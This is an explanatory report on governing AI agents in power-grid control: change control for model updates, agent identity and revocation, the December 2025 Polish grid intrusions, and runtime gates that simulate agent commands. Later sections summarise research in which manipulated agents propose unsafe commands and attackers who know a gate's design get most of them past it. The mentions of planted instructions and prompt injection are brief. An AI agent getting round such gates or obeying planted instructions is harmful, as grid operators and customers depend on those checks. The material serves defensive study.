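Because emergencies are rare, an average can favor the more dangerous of two controllers. For example, two controllers might be tested over a year of 8,760 hours, five of them emergencies. The first makes a serious error in nine ordinary hours and in none of the emergency hours. The second makes one in a single ordinary hour and in all five emergency hours. The second has the higher share of hours without a serious error, 99.93% against 99.90%, but almost any operator would prefer the first.

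Average accuracy is also misleading when the event that matters is rare. If one of a utility's 1,000 transformers fails in a given month, a model that catches it and wrongly flags 1% of the others is right 99% of the time, but it produces ten false alarms for one real warning. A model that never raises an alarm would be right 99.9% of the time. CISA therefore advises operators to compare false alarms with the number of real events.

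Tests should score emergencies separately and give more weight to severe failures, as Mylonas and colleagues do in some of their measures. Emergencies, like switching errors, are too rare in real operation to provide enough evidence quickly. Showing with 95% confidence that a controller fails in fewer than 1% of emergencies requires about 300 emergencies without a failure, which would take 60 years at five a year.

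Simulation can produce 300 cases in a day, but only of emergencies that somebody thought to simulate. Few test plans would have included the loose ground connections that sent zeros to Puerto Rico's relays. Simulated tests can justify confidence in how the model handles the faults they include. For other faults, the utility has to rely on limits outside the model, such as the ten-minute rule on the voltage regulator.

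### Updates that bypass change control

A utility approves the version of a component that it tested, but the supplier may change the component a month later. Utilities manage such changes through change control, the procedure for recording, testing and approving them. In North America, CIP-010 requires change control for medium- and high-impact systems. The utility keeps a baseline for each system that lists its operating system or firmware, installed software with version numbers, custom software, open network ports and security patches. It must authorize any change to a listed item and verify that security controls still work.

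A model update can leave everything on the list unchanged. For example, a supplier might replace the model that a utility's agent queries on the supplier's server. The utility's computer would still have the same operating system, connection software and open ports, so a comparison with the baseline would show no change. Yet the agent could now propose opening a different line for the same overload. Ampyx Cyber warns of such updates, and of employees who connect an approved tool to a new data source.

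This route matters most for advisory tools, since utilities can rarely show compliance when they use a hosted model for medium- or high-impact control. With a local model, someone at the utility has to install the new version. The change will show up against the baseline only if the utility has listed the model file as software, and a model file is easily mistaken for data. Even then, the check that CIP-010 requires covers security controls, not switching decisions, so an agent whose decisions have become worse would pass.

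Ampyx Cyber proposes a list of changes that should reopen an approval. For a new model version, the utility would record the provider, the exact model and its date, the supplier's release notes, its own test results and its decision on whether to return to the old version. The list also includes changes to human approval, so under the proposal a utility that removes an approval click, as Swissgrid did, should treat the result as a new component even if the model has not changed. The proposal fills a real gap and would take little extra work.

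### Four remedies and their cost

The simplest remedy is to pin the version, so the component keeps using the exact model the utility approved until the utility decides to change it. Pinning is easy with a local file, but with a hosted model it depends on the contract, and the supplier may eventually retire the old version. Pinning also does not prevent model drift, because the line keeps changing. CISA advises utilities to keep refining models with new data and to validate them in simulation before deployment, so a pinned model still needs an update schedule.

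Before an update, engineers can run regression tests, which repeat the original acceptance tests on the new version and compare the decisions. For the voltage controller, they would rerun the tests with the frozen sensor, the lost connection and the reversed line. A language model may answer the same case differently each time, so they have to run every case more than once. A new version can do better on average but fail a case that the old one passed, and engineers should examine each such case.

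Drift thresholds catch slower changes. CISA mentions statistical process control, a manufacturing method that raises an alarm when a measurement leaves its normal range. If the controller's daily average error in predicting voltage varied around zero during acceptance, with a standard deviation σ of 0.5 volts, an alarm set at three standard deviations would respond to daily errors above 1.5 volts. New solar panels that shift the error by 0.4 volts would rarely trigger it. But the average of *n* independent daily errors has a standard deviation of σ/√*n*, which is 0.1 volts over 25 days. An alarm on the 25-day average can therefore be set at 0.3 volts and can detect the shift within a month. Real errors are not fully independent, because sunny days tend to follow each other, so the practical limit has to be somewhat wider.

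The last remedy is renewed approval, and the amount of review should depend on what has changed. Retraining on last year's data may need only regression tests and a short shadow run. A component given new authority, such as control of a second regulator, should go through the hazard analysis again.

Testing delays updates, including those that fix security flaws. CIP-007 requires utilities to evaluate security patches at least every 35 days, and then to install them or adopt a plan for reducing the risk within another 35 days. If regression tests take two weeks and shadow running takes four, the utility either runs software with a known flaw for six weeks or installs a version whose behavior it hasn't checked. Neither choice is always right, because a flaw that an attacker can reach from the internet is usually more urgent than one on an isolated server.

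Contracts can reduce the conflict by requiring the supplier to deliver security fixes separately from changes to the model. This works for flaws in the operating system or network software, but not for weaknesses in the model itself, such as vulnerability to prompt injection, because fixing those also changes the model's behavior.

In that case, the utility can withdraw the component's authority while it tests the new version. The AI voltage controller prevents 20 hours of excess voltage a year compared with a well-adjusted conventional controller, so six weeks without it would add only a little over two hours of excess voltage on average. A utility that has let its conventional controller fall into disrepair cannot do this.

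## How should an AI agent prove its identity, and what may it reach?

Testing an AI agent thoroughly is of little use if an intruder can send commands in its name. A command to lower the voltage at a regulator may look the same whether it comes from the approved agent, an engineer or an attacker. Authentication verifies who sent the command, and authorization determines whether that sender is allowed to issue it, but neither establishes whether the command is safe for the grid at that moment.

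### How attackers used weak passwords in Poland

On 29 December 2025, attackers sabotaged control equipment at 30 or more wind and solar farms in Poland. According to the *Energy Sector Incident Report* by CERT Polska, one of the country's national incident response teams, they got in through a combined firewall and remote-access device at each site, which accepted logins from the internet with a password and no second factor. Companies in the sector commonly reuse accounts and passwords across sites, so one stolen password could give access to many sites.

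Much of the equipment inside still had default passwords. At most of the farms, the attackers logged in to the remote terminal units through an account named "Default" and installed corrupted firmware, which made the units restart endlessly. The farms kept generating power, but the distribution operators could no longer control them remotely. Some operator computers had a different administrator password from the usual one. The attackers tried and failed to break it, and left those machines undamaged. The comparison is incidental, but it shows the value of changing a password.

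CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* describes how attackers used a cellular router at a wind farm to break into a plant that supplies heat to about 50,000 people. The router's SIM card gave access to a private mobile network that the distribution operator used to reach remote sites, and a misconfiguration let any device on that network connect to any other. On this network they found a controller at the heating plant whose "admin" account still had its default password. They used the controller to enter the plant's control network, explored it for a week, and then shut down a steam turbine. Staff restored the plant before any customer lost heat or electricity.

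The plant at first blamed a contractor's engineers. According to CERT Polska (2026), the investigation took more than three months. The attackers had wrecked the controller they entered through, and staff had erased the logs on other controllers by resetting them. CISA and the US Department of Energy responded by advising operators to make suppliers change default passwords, as Manufacturing Business Technology's *Poland Energy Sector Cyber Incident Highlights OT and ICS Security Gaps* reports.

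The stolen and default passwords belonged to ordinary devices and remote users, so the attacks are evidence about credentials rather than AI. But an AI agent with a shared or default password would have given the attackers another way in, possibly with permission to operate many devices.

### From identity to revocation

Two non-binding US government documents each cover half of the problem. *Adapting Zero Trust Principles to Operational Technology* (CISA, 2026), written with the FBI and the Departments of War, Energy and State, covers control systems but not AI agents. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a NIST draft, covers agents, but only in business uses such as office work and software development. "Zero trust" means checking identity, context and risk before granting access, even from inside the network,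 because an intruder may already be there.

An agent first needs a machine identity, a credential that belongs to a program or device rather than a person. It usually consists of a private key, a matching public key, and a certificate. The agent signs messages with the secret private key, and others check the signatures with the public key. A certificate authority that the utility trusts issues the certificate, which links the public key to the agent. If each agent has its own identity, a control system can distinguish it from engineers and other agents. A thief who copies the private key can still impersonate the agent, so the utility should keep the key in a security chip that signs messages without releasing it. The chip doesn't protect against prompt injection, because a misled agent still signs with its own key.

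In mutual certificate authentication, the agent and the gateway both present certificates, whereas only the website presents one when a browser connects to an ordinary website. Each side proves that it has the matching private key by signing data from that connection. An intruder therefore cannot pose as the agent by replaying an old exchange, or pose as the gateway and feed the agent false measurements. A genuine gateway can still pass on wrong readings from a corroded sensor, because the check covers only the gateway's identity.

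The certificate identifies the agent, and a token shows what the agent may do right now. An authorization server issues the token, a small signed permit that expires after a few minutes. A five-minute token copied by a thief at a random moment remains valid for two and a half minutes on average. The utility can also tie the token to the agent's certificate, so that the token is useless without the agent's key. But an intruder who controls the agent's server can request a new token every five minutes, as the agent does.

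When an agent acts on someone's behalf, the system also needs to identify that person. OAuth 2.0, a widely used authorization standard that Booth and colleagues want to apply to agents, has an extension that lets a token identify both the user and the program acting for them. This prevents an agent's actions from being logged as an engineer's own. The token doesn't prove that the engineer wanted each action, because an engineer who asks an agent to keep the voltage below 124 volts has approved a goal and left the agent to choose the steps.

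Least privilege means giving the agent only the rights it needs for its task. CISA suggests setting rights for single data points in a controller, so that a program could read a voltage but not change the setting beside it. This limits the damage from a misled agent or a stolen key, but the agent can still take a wrong action within its rights. Least privilege is also hard to apply to agents because, as Booth and colleagues point out, a utility may not be able to predict which actions an agent will need to take.

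To revoke an agent's access, a utility has to stop issuing it tokens, cancel its certificate and close its current sessions. If the utility only disables the agent's account, a token issued earlier may keep working until it expires, and an open connection may last even longer. Revocation does not reverse commands that devices have already carried out.

Many companies cannot revoke access quickly. In a survey of 2,317 IT and security professionals by Netwrix (2026), which sells identity-security products, 76% of organizations could not immediately revoke unneeded standing access, and the same share did not fully govern or monitor their machine identities. In a survey by SANS Institute (2026), a security training organization, 92% did not replace machine credentials every 90 days. Yet just over 40% of the organizations in Netwrix's survey let AI agents access sensitive data and perform vital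 tasks, according to *Companies are failing to keep up with AI's sprawl* (Geller, 2026).

In Netwrix's best-known result, 43% of organizations where AI had greatly increased the number of identities had suffered a breach in the past year, compared with 11% of those where AI had not materially changed access. This correlation may not be causal, because companies that adopt AI quickly may also be larger, attract more attackers or notice more breaches. The gap persisted among organizations that were ahead in governing machine identities, which weakens the case for the kind of product Netwrix sells.

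Oil Review Middle East's *71% of organisations reported minimum one identity breach last year* describes a survey by Sophos, another security vendor, in which energy, oil and gas companies and utilities had the highest rate of identity breaches, at 80.3%. Both vendors asked about whole companies, so their figures are weak evidence about control rooms.

### One step on a voltage regulator

In an invented example, an AI agent on the business network helps manage voltage on a suburban line. At noon an engineer logs in with a password and a physical token, and asks the agent to keep customers' voltage between 116 and 124 volts until one o'clock. At 12:04 the reading at the far end of the line is 124.4 volts. The agent asks to lower regulator 14 by one step, which would bring the voltage to about 123.7.

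The agent's server connects to an authorization server, and the two check each other's certificates. The authorization server then confirms that this engineer may adjust regulator 14, that the agent may do so for the engineer, and that the task is still open. It issues a token with these contents:

| Field | Value |
| --- | --- |
| On behalf of | Engineer 117 |
| Acting program | Voltage agent, approved version 3 |
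| Device | Regulator 14 |
| Action and limit | Lower by one step, once |
| Valid | 12:04 to 12:09 |

The agent presents the token to a gateway in the buffer network, a zone between the business network and the control network. The gateway checks the token's signature and time, and compares the token with the request. If the agent requests two steps, or regulator 15, the gateway refuses even though the agent is genuine. The gateway also marks the token as used, so a copy of the request fails.

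A runtime gate then checks whether the step is safe for the line. If the gate approves, the gateway writes a new message in the regulator controller's protocol and sends it. The agent has no direct connection to the controller, so it can send the controller only messages that the gateway can write. The controller lowers the regulator by one step and reports the new position.

If the controller's software allows it, the authorization server, the gateway and the controller each record the event under the same request number. CISA recommends sending logs of privileged sessions out of the control network over a path that gives no access back in. An intruder who resets a device, as the attackers in Poland did, would then destroy only the local copy of the logs.

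Project Navi, a small company, proposed a similar arrangement in its comments to NIST. In its design, a hardened broker sits between an untrusted software-development agent and a third program, which does the privileged work with temporary permissions. The proposal suggests that the structure is not specific to power grids, but it offers no evidence from a grid.

If the agent used a shared service account instead, the regulator would move in the same way, but anyone reviewing the command later could not tell from the account alone whether the agent had sent it.

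| Question | Separate identity with delegation | Shared account |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who sent the command? | Voltage agent, version 3 | "grid_service" |
| For whom? | Engineer 117 | Unknown |
| What could the sender do? | Lower regulator 14 by one step | Anything that any user of the account needs |
| How can the utility stop it? | Revoke the agent's certificate | Change the password, which also locks out everyone else |

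The last two rows matter as much as the missing names. A shared account has the combined rights of all its users, so an agent that needs one regulator may also get access to breakers that another program needs. During an incident, staff may hesitate to disable the account because they don't know what else will stop. CISA accepts that some older equipment supports only one account, which operators have to share. In that case, the gateway can hold the password and log in for the agent, and the gateway's own log records the names that the device cannot.

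### Field devices that cannot check the sender

In the example, the controller trusts the gateway, but many field devices can't even check that a request came from the gateway. A request in Modbus, a simple industrial protocol from 1979, contains little more than a device address, a code for the action, and the data. Some versions add a checksum to detect transmission errors, but anyone can calculate a correct one. Basic DNP3, which is common between control centers and substations, doesn't authenticate the sender either, so any computer that can reach a controller using either protocol this way can operate it.

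Secure versions add a proof. In DNP3 Secure Authentication, the controller can answer a critical command *m* with a challenge that contains a random number. The sender and the controller share a secret key K, and the sender uses it to calculate a short code from the challenge *c* and the command:

tag = HMAC(K, *c* ‖ *m*)

HMAC is a standard function whose result nobody can feasibly calculate without the key, and ‖ joins the two pieces of data. The controller does the same calculation and carries out the command only if the results match. They won't match if an attacker alters the command or replays an old answer, because the challenge is different each time. The tag doesn't hide the command from eavesdroppers or protect against an attacker who has taken over the gateway that holds K. It normally proves only that the gateway sent the command, so the names of the agent and the engineer appear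 only in the gateway's records.

IEC 62351, a family of international standards, covers more of the power industry's protocols. It includes encrypted connections, authentication for DNP3 and related protocols, protection for messages within substations, and key management. One part lets devices grant rights by role. The predefined roles include viewer, operator and engineer, but not an AI agent acting for an engineer, so the utility would have to define that role.

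If a device is too old for any of this, the utility can put a gateway in front of it that wraps the old protocol in an encrypted, authenticated connection. Help Net Security's *Why secure OT protocols still struggle to catch on* notes that this protects nothing beyond the gateway's coverage. Someone who plugs a laptop into the cable between the gateway and the device can still send commands.

These remedies are far from universal. CISA said in February 2026, as quoted by MeriTalk, that secure versions of industrial protocols "have been available for over two decades" without wide adoption. WaterISAC's *CISA Releases “Barriers to Secure OT Communication” Guidance for Owners and Operators* (2026) reports that CISA investigated why by working with equipment makers and standards bodies and interviewing owners and operators in energy and four other sectors. Operators said that upgrading a component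 for secure communication can cost as much as the component originally did, and most found certificates hard to manage. Responsibility is often unclear too, because operations staff look after the devices while the security team looks after the certificates.

Interviews are more useful for explaining low adoption than for measuring it, but the Polish attacks provide a concrete example. Some of the damaged terminal units could check the digital signature on new firmware, but CERT Polska found that nobody had switched this feature on at any of the sites. The feature also had a known flaw that could have let the attackers bypass it, so switching it on might not have been enough without a later update.

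Some of the reluctance is reasonable. A utility with 2,000 field devices and one-year certificates must renew five or six certificates a day. If one renewal in a thousand fails unnoticed, two devices a year will start to reject genuine commands, perhaps during a storm. Richard Groome of the security firm e2e-assure argues in Industrial News' *CISA flags OT comms barriers for operators* (2026) that many sites cannot safely add cryptography to existing equipment and will need monitoring and layered controls instead.

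CISA's zero-trust guide therefore favors signing messages over encrypting everything. Unencrypted messages remain readable after a certificate expires, so operations can continue, but only if the device accepts commands with expired certificates, which weakens the protection. Utilities can set different rules for different senders. A controller could reject an agent's command when the certificate has expired, because conventional automation can take over, but accept an operator's emergency command and raise an alarm.

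For most uses of AI, speed is a weaker objection to signing. Operators worry that signing could delay certain protection messages beyond their three-millisecond limit, according to Help Net Security. That limit matters for relays, but a voltage regulator that moves at most once every ten minutes leaves plenty of time for a signature.

### Sending commands into a network built to send data out

Many devices cannot protect themselves, so utilities rely heavily on the surrounding network to protect them. CISA describes the usual design as mostly one-way, with OT systems pushing data out and few connections leading in. A forecasting model on the business network fits this design well because the control network can send it a copy of the measurements without accepting anything in return.

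The strictest version uses a data diode, a hardware link that carries data in only one direction. Even an intruder with every password cannot send a command back through it. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and partner agencies published similar principles in January 2026. Rockwell Automation's *Secure Connectivity Principles for Operational Technology* summarizes one of them as making all traffic outbound-only and granting access only when someone needs it. Waterfall Security, which sells one-way hardware, interprets the principles in *How to Apply the NCSC/CISA 2026 Guidance* as a push-only rule that such hardware can enforce. However, NCSC New Zealand's *Secure connectivity principles for operational technology (OT)* (2026) describes the principles as goals, not minimum requirements.

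People who work on the control network from outside normally go through a jump host, a hardened computer in the buffer network that serves as the only entrance. CISA strongly recommends one, with multi-factor authentication and continuous monitoring. However, a jump host offers little protection if attackers can use its logins. At a large Polish heat and power plant, the remote-access portal had stored some users' jump-host credentials, so the attackers could open a session without entering another password. Security software later blocked their attempt to wipe the plant's computers.

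An AI agent fits poorly into this arrangement. A jump host typically gives a person a full remote desktop, which is far more than an agent needs to adjust a regulator. Multi-factor authentication loses much of its value if the agent's server stores both the password and the secret that generates the second code, because an intruder can steal both at once. It makes more sense for the engineer to pass the multi-factor check when starting the task, and for the agent to authenticate with a key in a security chip.

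An agent that sends commands back also needs an inbound connection, which a strictly one-way design doesn't have. The utility could keep the diode and have an operator enter the agent's proposals by hand, which is safest for the network but limits the agent to recommendations. Alternatively, the utility could move the agent inside the control network so that its commands don't have to cross the boundary. The agent's model updates and documents would still have to cross it, and they can carry a planted instruction.

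Another option is to leave the agent outside the control network and have a program inside collect the agent's requests from the buffer network every few seconds. The program opens every connection from inside, so the design satisfies a literal outbound-only rule, but commands still travel inward. A utility that adopts this design should assess it as a command path into the control network.

If a command path is necessary, it should accept as few different commands as possible. Forty regulators that can each go up or down by one step need only 80 commands. Engineers can list and test them all, and make the gateway reject everything else. They could not make such a list for a remote desktop session. A narrow path also makes monitoring easier. CISA treats heavy inbound traffic, especially commands from outside, as a possible sign of poor network separation. That sign would be harder to interpret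 if an agent sent commands all day over a broader path.

CISA's guide also advises against connecting the identity systems of the business and control networks, so that stolen office credentials do not work in the control room. An agent on the business network therefore needs a second identity for the control network, which the control side issues and can cancel. The guide says each zone should be able to run its critical functions without outside networks, so a utility shouldn't let the control network depend on an authorization server in the cloud. CISA also insists on emergency accounts that work when normal access fails. An agent should never have the credentials for one, since these accounts are meant to bypass the limits that make using an agent acceptable.

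### What remains in dispute

The NIST draft lists existing standards that a future project could try out, including OAuth, OpenID Connect for authentication, and SPIFFE, which gives running programs cryptographic identities. In the draft, NIST also asks the public how agents should get identities, prove their authority and have it revoked. *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026) reports that the draft received over 600 formal responses. The consultancy IDMWORKS reports that NIST also started an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026, which covers research on agent identity. The eventual guide may well help utilities, but none of the draft's possible use cases involves equipment that can cause physical harm.

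One of its questions is how an agent should act on a user's behalf. Letting the agent inherit the user's rights is simple, and the agent can then never do more than that person. But an engineer may have rights over 200 devices when the task concerns one, and a planted instruction could use all 200. Giving the agent only its own fixed rights creates the opposite problem. A contractor who may not touch any regulator could ask an agent that can move 40 of them. A safer rule allows only what the engineer (U), the agent (G) and the task (T) all permit:

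allowed = U ∩ G ∩ T

Under this rule, the agent handling the 12:04 request can reach only one regulator. If it discovers halfway through that it needs a second, it has to stop and ask, and engineers who tire of these requests may start to define tasks too broadly. The rule also assumes that a person made the request. For an agent that runs every night without one, the utility could name the component's owner as the user, but then the log would no longer show that anyone asked for a particular action.

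Agents can also start other agents. For example, a planning agent might create one sub-agent to study voltages and another to write commands. If both use the parent's credentials, the log can't show which one acted. If each gets its own, the utility may have to track thousands of identities that exist for only a few minutes. According to Oil Review Middle East's account of the Sophos survey, sub-agents can also create new credentials with broad and lasting access. Tokens could record the whole chain from the engineer to the last sub-agent, with each link allowed to pass on only some of its rights. For grid control, the utility can more simply restrict command rights to a single program, because sub-agents that calculate or write text don't need credentials for the gateway.

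It is less clear whether an agent should keep its identity when its model changes. If the certificate belongs to one approved model version, a replacement cannot log in until somebody approves it, which would catch the silent updates that ordinary change control misses. But an urgent security fix could then lock the agent out at a bad time, and the agent's record would be harder to follow over several years. If the model runs on a vendor's servers, the utility may also have to rely on the vendor to say which version is running. A reasonable compromise is to give the agent a permanent name and a separate version label, as in the token above, with permissions that depend on both.

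The Box Commons' *Comment on NCCoE AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026) argues that an agent's identity is incomplete without verified evidence of safe behavior. The little-known group wants agents to hold a safety certificate before they do sensitive work. The idea is sound in principle, since a valid key doesn't show that an agent has good judgment. But current tests of grid agents are too narrow to support a general certificate, and a certificate covering only the tested tasks would add little to the utility's own approval.

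Revoking access is hardest when a site is offline, because a disconnected substation cannot receive notice that the utility has canceled a certificate. Short-lived tokens partly solve this because they expire without any message, provided the device's clock is right. If tokens last five minutes, a thief loses access within five minutes of the connection failing, but so does an approved agent at the site. Twelve-hour tokens allow both the agent and the thief to continue through most outages.

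The Polish attacks suggest choosing the short period for agents. The attackers cut off communication with the farms, so an outage may come just when the utility most needs to revoke access. Operators on site still need emergency accounts so that they can act. An agent that runs inside the substation also needs a physical switch there that disconnects it from the controllers, since it may be able to keep sending commands without a new token from outside.

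## How can a command be checked before it reaches equipment?

A valid token lets an agent lower regulator 14 by one step at 12:04, but whether the step is safe depends on the state of the line. Fixed checks examine only the command, such as whether a requested voltage is within a set range. A runtime gate also predicts how the command would affect the network and blocks it if it would violate a limit. Fixed checks have long been routine in substations, but gates for AI agents are new and exist mainly in simulation.

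### Fixed limits

A controller can accept only a short list of commands and limit each command's range and how often it may repeat. Engineers can also add interlocks, which block a command unless other equipment is in the right position. The table applies these limits to the suburban voltage regulator.

| Limit | On the voltage regulator | What can still go wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Allowed commands | Raise or lower by one step | The agent steps in the wrong direction |
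| Range | Target between 116 and 124 volts | A frozen sensor hides that the voltage is already too high |
| Rate of change | One step every ten minutes | The agent takes six wrong steps in an hour |
| Interlock | No automatic steps while power enters from the line's other end | A switch reports the wrong position |

Limits on commands belong in the controller that moves the equipment, because a command from an agent may never pass through the operator's screen. Automation World's *Top 20 Secure PLC Coding Practices* summarizes rules for programmable logic controllers (PLCs), the small industrial computers that run much of this equipment. One rule is to check values from the operator's screen again in the controller. Dale Peterson, a backer of the project, claims in *its out top 20 secure plc coding practices* (2021) that this rule would certainly have prevented a reported attack on a water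 plant in Oldsmar, Florida, where a chemical setting jumped far above its normal level. That is plausible for an extreme value, but a range check does not stop a harmful value inside the range.

ISA, a professional society for automation engineers, says it is wrong to assume that controllers can skip checking their inputs because those inputs come from a physical process. Setpoints and timers are inputs too, and a program can set them to anything. When a value is out of range, the controller can substitute a harmless default or raise an alert, according to Instrumentation Tools' *#8 PLC Best Practices*. If an AI agent sent the command, the controller should also tell the agent that it was rejected, since the agent might otherwise plan its next step as if the command had worked.

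Substation switches have stricter checks. WinCC OA's *IEC 61850 Control Model* explains that under IEC 61850, an international standard for substation communication, a program cannot move a switch just by writing a new value. In the select-before-operate method, the sender first reserves the switch and then sends the command. ManualsLib's *Bay control REC670 2.1 IEC* describes an ABB substation controller that gives permission only after evaluating interlocks and a synchrocheck, which compares the voltages on both sides of an open breaker before it closes.

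A typical interlock protects disconnectors, the switches that isolate equipment for maintenance. According to another manual on ManualsLib, disconnectors have limited switching capacity, so a breaker normally has to interrupt the current first. The ABB controller can also override interlocks and the synchrocheck. Operators may need this override when a position sensor fails, but an agent should have no access to it.

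Fixed limits also work on language models. Mylonas, Foti and Varvarigos (2026), in *A Governance-Aware Large Language Model Orchestrated Agentic Digital Twin*, put a layer of rules between a model and a digital twin of the Greek transmission grid. The layer allows only listed tools, caps the number of steps, and requires an operator's approval for actions with side effects. Each approval works once, for one tool with one set of inputs. The layer also takes every number in an answer from a conventional calculation.

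The researchers ran 118 tasks, some with hostile inputs, three times on each of four language models. The rules held in all 1,416 runs. When the researchers removed the layer, the model carried out the action without approval in all 45 runs that required approval. The layer added only 12 to 16 milliseconds per request. *PowerChain to PowerDAG* (2026) similarly found that an agent for grid studies became more reliable when software blocked its invalid tool calls before they ran.

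A utility can therefore enforce such rules without relying on the model to follow them. But the rules do not check how an approved action would affect the grid, so a command to open one of the two parallel lines at a busy hour would still pass. To catch such a command, the utility has to calculate its effect before the breaker opens.

### From backup controllers to runtime gates

Long before language models existed, engineers had to supervise controllers they could not fully verify. One solution is the simplex architecture, which Xia traces to a 2001 article by the computer scientist Lui Sha. An advanced controller runs the equipment while a simpler, verified one stands by, and a decision module switches to the simpler one before the advanced one can cause harm. Timing the switch is difficult because the module must act while the backup can still recover, but not so early that the advanced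 controller hardly ever runs.

*A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture with Application to Microgrids* (Damare, Roy and Smolka, 2022) applies this design to a microgrid, a small local grid, with a neural network as the advanced controller. The researchers calculated the switching point from a barrier certificate, a mathematical proof that the backup keeps the system within its limits. The microgrid stayed safe even when they attacked the neural network.

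Shielding leaves the learned controller in charge but overrides its unsafe actions. *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (2025) describes it as a widely adopted technique. Some shields use a control barrier function *b*, which measures the remaining distance to a limit. The distance may shrink, but only in proportion to what is left:

d*b*/d*t* ≥ −α · *b*

Suppose frequency must stay above 49.5 hertz and is now at 49.7, so *b* is 0.2. If α is 0.5 per second (an illustrative value), frequency may fall by at most 0.1 hertz per second. At 49.6 hertz it may fall by at most 0.05 hertz per second, and at the limit it may not fall at all. If a planned action would let frequency fall faster, the filter replaces that action with the closest one that meets the condition.

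*Decentralized Control Barrier Function Filters for Frequency Containment With Inverters* (2026) tested such filters in simulations of a grid with 39 buses (points where lines, generators or loads connect). The filters helped contain frequency, but it could still cross the limit if a filter reacted too slowly or an inverter was already at full power. Better software could speed up the filter but not raise the inverter's maximum power.

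Besides a correct formula, a filter needs fresh state estimates with justified error bounds, a feasible corrective action, and a fallback for when the calculation fails, according to the survey *Physical AI* (2026). Xia points out that simplex and shielding both assume that the monitor's readings match the true state of the system. If the monitor reads 49.7 hertz when the frequency is 49.5, it will act too late, even if engineers have proved its rule correct.

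### TwinGridShield: simulating each command

Rafy (2026), in *TwinGridShield*, applied shielding to language-model agents. The agent may propose four kinds of command: change a generator's output, open a line or transformer, disconnect some load, or do nothing. The gate then simulates the command on a network twin and applies this rule:

G(*x*, *a*) = 1[*a* is a well-formed command] · 1[*f*(*x*, *a*) ∈ S]

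Here *x* is the estimated state of the grid, *a* is the command, *f* is the twin's prediction, and S is the set of safe states. Each bracket equals 1 if its statement is true and 0 if it is false, so the gate releases a command only if both statements are true. A state is safe if the network stays connected, every line and generator stays within its limits, and disconnected load stays within a set limit. If the gate refuses a command, no equipment moves, and the gate passes the list of broken limits to an operator or a separately certified controller.

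For the two parallel lines, this gate would predict a flow of 700 megawatts on a line that can carry 500, so it would block the command. At three in the morning, when the predicted flow would be 400 megawatts, it would allow the same command.

Rafy tested the gate on a standard 14-bus network with five generators and 20 branches. Rafy simulated a manipulated agent with a random program set to choose unsafe commands 84% of the time. The program proposed 421 unsafe commands in 500 trials. A format check stopped none of them, and a filter for suspicious text let 210 through. The gate released none, and it also approved every safe command in another 500 trials without manipulation.

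Rafy used the same model, measurements and limits to label commands as unsafe and to decide which ones the gate should block, so only a programming error could have produced an unsafe release. The absence of unsafe releases shows that the software follows its own rule, as Rafy acknowledges, but not that the rule would protect a real grid, or how often a real language model would propose something unsafe.

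Rafy's more informative experiment gave the gate wrong data. The table shows how many of the truly unsafe commands it then approved.

| Error in the gate's data | 5% error | 10% error | 20% error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Load at each bus too high or too low by up to this amount | 1.9% | 4.0% | 5.6% |
| True line ratings below the recorded ones by this amount | 10.2% | 16.9% | 30.1% |

Errors in load partly cancel out because some are too high and others too low. Optimistic ratings do more harm because they all make the grid look stronger than it is. Experts alleged that Puerto Rico's protection models used the wrong conductor size, which suggests that such errors occur in practice.

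A gate that allowed only 80% of each recorded rating would have covered the worst case in this experiment. But where the records are correct, it would leave a fifth of each line's capacity unused.

### When the agent and the gate share the same evidence

Rafy's gate can be wrong because its data is wrong. In *Agreement Is Not Assurance*, Xia examines a worse case, in which the agent and the gate rely on the same false data from faulty instruments and records. If that data makes an action look safe, the agent proposes it and the gate approves it, so the gate's approval is not independent confirmation that the action is safe.

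In the study, the operator caps how much power solar plants on a distribution network may export, and an agent asks to relax the caps. Exporting more power raises the voltage, which must stay at or below 1.050 per unit (105% of nominal), the same limit as the 126 volts on the suburban line.

Xia assumes an attacker who can falsify the data that solar plants send through their vendors' cloud services, but not data from the utility's own sensors or smart meters. Utilities normally look for bad data by checking whether measurements contradict each other. Few other instruments measure what the solar plants report, so false reports cause few contradictions. Xia cites a 2025 disclosure of 46 vulnerabilities in three inverter vendors' products as evidence that such access is realistic.

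Xia's independent-evidence gate starts with the ordinary check on the network twin. If the request passes, the gate reads four smart meters at the places where the twin predicts the largest rise in voltage. For each meter *j*, it requires:

*y*_*j* + Δ*v*_*j* ≤ V_max + τ

In an illustrative case, the voltage limit V_max is 1.050, the tolerance τ is zero, and the command's predicted voltage rise Δ*v* is 0.006. The ordinary gate adds the rise to a state estimate of 1.041, gets 1.047, and approves the command. If the meter reading *y* is 1.047, the independent-evidence gate adds the same rise to that reading, gets 1.053, and refuses the command because the result exceeds the limit.

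The gate can also apply a quarter or half of the request as a trial and compare the actual change in voltage with the twin's prediction. This tests whether the twin responds as the real network does.

Xia simulated a standard 123-bus network with 26 solar systems totaling 8.13 megawatts. The operator's model was separate from the simulated "true" grid, so Xia could compare each decision with what would have happened on that grid. The 1,654 requests were deliberately difficult, because every safe one would bring the highest voltage to within 1% of the limit. The results below show why stricter use of the same evidence didn't help much.

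| Gate | Unsafe requests approved under attack | Safe requests refused without an attack |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Network twin with bad-data tests | 95% | 3% |
| Same, with a 0.5% safety margin | 71% | 51% |
| Same, with a 1% safety margin | 22% | 100% |
| Twin plus a comparison of four smart meters with the estimate | 58% | 4% |
| Independent-evidence gate with trial step | 3.1% | 22% |

A larger margin stopped more attacks, but only by refusing most or all safe requests. Comparing the meters with the state estimate was also weak, because the attacker could keep the difference within the meters' normal error. The independent-evidence gate did better because it used the meter reading in place of the estimate, so it didn't need to detect a false estimate.

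Letting the meter readings override the other data also mattered. Xia tried adding the same four readings to the state estimator, which weighs all measurements together. With both designs tuned to refuse a similar share of safe requests, the estimator approved 32% of unsafe requests and the direct check approved 8%. The false measurements outweighed the meter readings, so most of the error remained. Giving the solar plants' data much less weight reduced the share of unsafe requests the estimator approved to about 10%, but the utility would have to know in advance which data to distrust.

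### What happened when the attacker knew the gate

The 3.1% comes from attacks designed against the ordinary gate. When Xia let the attacker design attacks for each gate, 87% of unsafe requests got through the new one. The new gate added the twin's prediction of the voltage rise to independent meter readings, but the prediction itself wasn't independent, so the attacker could make the twin underestimate the rise.

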